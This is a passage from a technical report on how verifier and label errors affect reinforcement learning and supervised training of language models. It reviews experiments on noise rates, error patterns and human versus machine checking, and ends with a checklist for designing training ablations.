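With 20% of groups reversed, the average push is still in the right direction but only 60% as strong. At 50%, the pushes cancel out. Actual training also limits the size of each update, so the signal's strength doesn't scale exactly this way.

The results broadly follow the formula. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 374 problems, with up to six seeds per setting, and scored it on 90 others with a correct verifier. With clean training, it averaged 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. It stayed within one point of this score with up to 20% of groups reversed, lost two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The uncertainty is wide, though. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

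Tolerance also depends on the measure. At 40%, the chance that the model's first program passes every test fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, while the chance that at least one of 16 programs succeeds did not change.

Errors at the same rate harmed training more in some patterns than in others. Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of test results in four patterns and compared the best score Qwen3-8B reached with each. The clean runs reached 0.900. Errors that affected all the attempts in a group alike left the score at 0.891 or 0.893, depending on the pattern. Errors that affected single attempts or single test results lowered it to 0.864 and 0.854, respectively. These errors distort the comparison between attempts, which is all GRPO learns from. Most patterns had only one or two runs per model, so the exact differences are uncertain.

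Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with models that predict whether a program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter verifier gave a best score of 0.871, and training with a 4-billion-parameter one gave 0.704, compared with 0.487 before training. Each figure comes from a single run. The verifiers differ in both the number and kinds of mistakes they make, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the gap.

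These tolerance figures don't apply to wrong labels in a dataset. The simulated verifier redraws its errors each time a question comes up, so they partly cancel over many repetitions, but a wrong label stays the same every time. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a single number, J, to predict whether training can tolerate a verifier's errors. J is the share of right answers the verifier passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. The theory predicts that errors mainly slow learning when J is above zero, but that wrong answers multiply until they dominate when J is below zero. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors reproduced the boundary at zero. A verifier that passes 80% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, so a model should still learn from it.

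J can be well above zero for a whole dataset but negative for particular questions. When the key to the clinic question is 10:50, the verifier accepts none of the five right answers and two of the three wrong ones, so J is −0.67. Whether the model learns the mistake depends partly on the other questions. If they reward counting intervals correctly, one bad question should do little harm. If a script made the same error in every question about appointments, nothing in the training set would correct it.

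*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests the damaging kind of error by replacing a share of the right answers with the wrong answer that the model gives most often. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models did almost as well in testing as they did with clean labels. This is a better result than the clinic example suggests, perhaps because each wrong label came from a different mistake, so there was no common rule to learn. But on MATH, the set of competition problems, a Llama model fitted the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones. The combinations of model and subject with the fastest learning from clean labels also had the worst results with wrong ones, which suggests that those models were memorising.

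Some papers reported that models learned almost as well from entirely wrong labels as from correct ones. But Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that the supposedly wrong data contained correct labels. After they removed these, models trained on the remaining wrong labels did 8% to 10% worse in mathematics than models trained on clean ones. Training methods designed to resist noise did no better than basic GRPO.

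The arbitrary key in the clinic example probably explains why the loss is not larger for a dataset with no right answers. If the model rarely produces the wrong answers in the key, it earns almost no rewards and stays close to where it started, so the loss is roughly the improvement it missed out on.

Real annotation errors seem to harm training more than arbitrary ones. When Zhu and Kang trained models to write database queries from data containing human annotation errors, accuracy was 5% to 12% lower than with clean data, although only some of the labels were wrong. Annotators' mistakes tend to follow patterns that a model can learn, such as counting duplicate entries that should count once.

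In supervised training, a wrong label pushes the model towards that label whether or not the model would ever have produced it, so even an arbitrary wrong label does some harm. With enough examples, though, random errors should partly cancel out. If 14% of labels are wrong at random, the right label is still the most common one for every kind of item, and a model can learn to be more accurate than its labels. GUI-Shepherd's judge, however, was only 86.3% accurate after training on GPT-4o labels that were 86% accurate. The judge could reach at least 94.9% with better labels, so GPT-4o's errors were probably systematic and the judge learned them.

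### The missing test of human checking

None of these ablations isolates the effect of human verification. In the MedCalc-Bench experiment, Gemini produced the better training labels, and the physicians labelled only test items. In GUI-Shepherd, people wrote labels from scratch, which costs more than checking GPT-4o's labels would have. Models did the checking in VeriSciQA, *Zooming without Zooming v2* and UniEvo-VL, and scripts produced the artificial errors.

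The retraining in the RVL-CDIP audit comes closest to testing human verification of automatically generated labels, because volunteers had checked the labels. But people had probably assigned the original labels too, so the experiment measures the value of human review for an old human-labelled collection. Zhu and Kang's database experiment also concerns human errors.

The value of human review can't be inferred from that of machine checks. A person can catch mistakes that all models share, which no panel of models will flag, and these are the mistakes that a model learns most easily. A person can also anchor on the automatic label and leave it in place. Which effect is larger has to be measured, and an experiment to do so would compare four training sets built from the same automatic labels:

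| Training set | Difference that it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Automatic labels, unchecked | The starting point |
| The same items after a machine check | What the machine check adds |
| The same items after a human check | What people add beyond the machine |
| Unchecked labels plus as many more as the reviewers' wages would buy | Whether the money would do more good as extra data |

If a check removes items from one set, the builder has to drop the same number at random from the other sets of that size, so that only the labels differ. The last set is deliberately larger.

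### A checklist for training ablations

1. Equal size. Each version should have the same number of examples and the same number of training updates. VeriSciQA and *Zooming without Zooming v2* matched the number of examples, which rules out the simplest explanation for a gain.

2. Equal difficulty. Before training, the builder can let the starting model attempt every item several times and record how often it matches a trusted label. Sampling both versions to have the same mix of success rates then removes most of the difference in difficulty. The trusted labels matter here, because a wrong label makes an easy item look hard.

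3. Independent test labels. The people who label the test should see neither set of training labels, and they should label a random sample of items as well as contested ones. If the only available key comes from one of the two labelling methods, the builder can grade by both keys and report both gaps. A gain that appears under one key and vanishes under the other probably comes from shared conventions.

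4. Several seeds. The spread between runs should appear next to the gap. Repeating the comparison with different training settings, as Ye and colleagues did, is a partial substitute. The builder should also choose the stopping point in advance.

5. Enough test items. The three-task difference in GUI-Shepherd is 2.6 points. If the outcomes of the two agents were independent, it would take about 5,300 tasks per agent to detect a true difference of that size four times out of five. Testing both agents on the same tasks helps a great deal. If their outcomes differed on only a tenth of the tasks, about 1,200 would be enough.

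6. Cost per point gained. Suppose reviewers spend three minutes on each of 5,000 labels, or 250 hours in all, and the trained model improves by two points. The price is 125 hours per point. If the same wages would buy enough extra automatic labels to gain 1.5 points, the price of that option is about 167 hours per point, and the review is the better purchase. Machine checks need the same accounting. VeriSciQA's pipeline made about 81 model calls for each question it kept, and at its top speed of 1,200 questions a day the full dataset would take 17 days.
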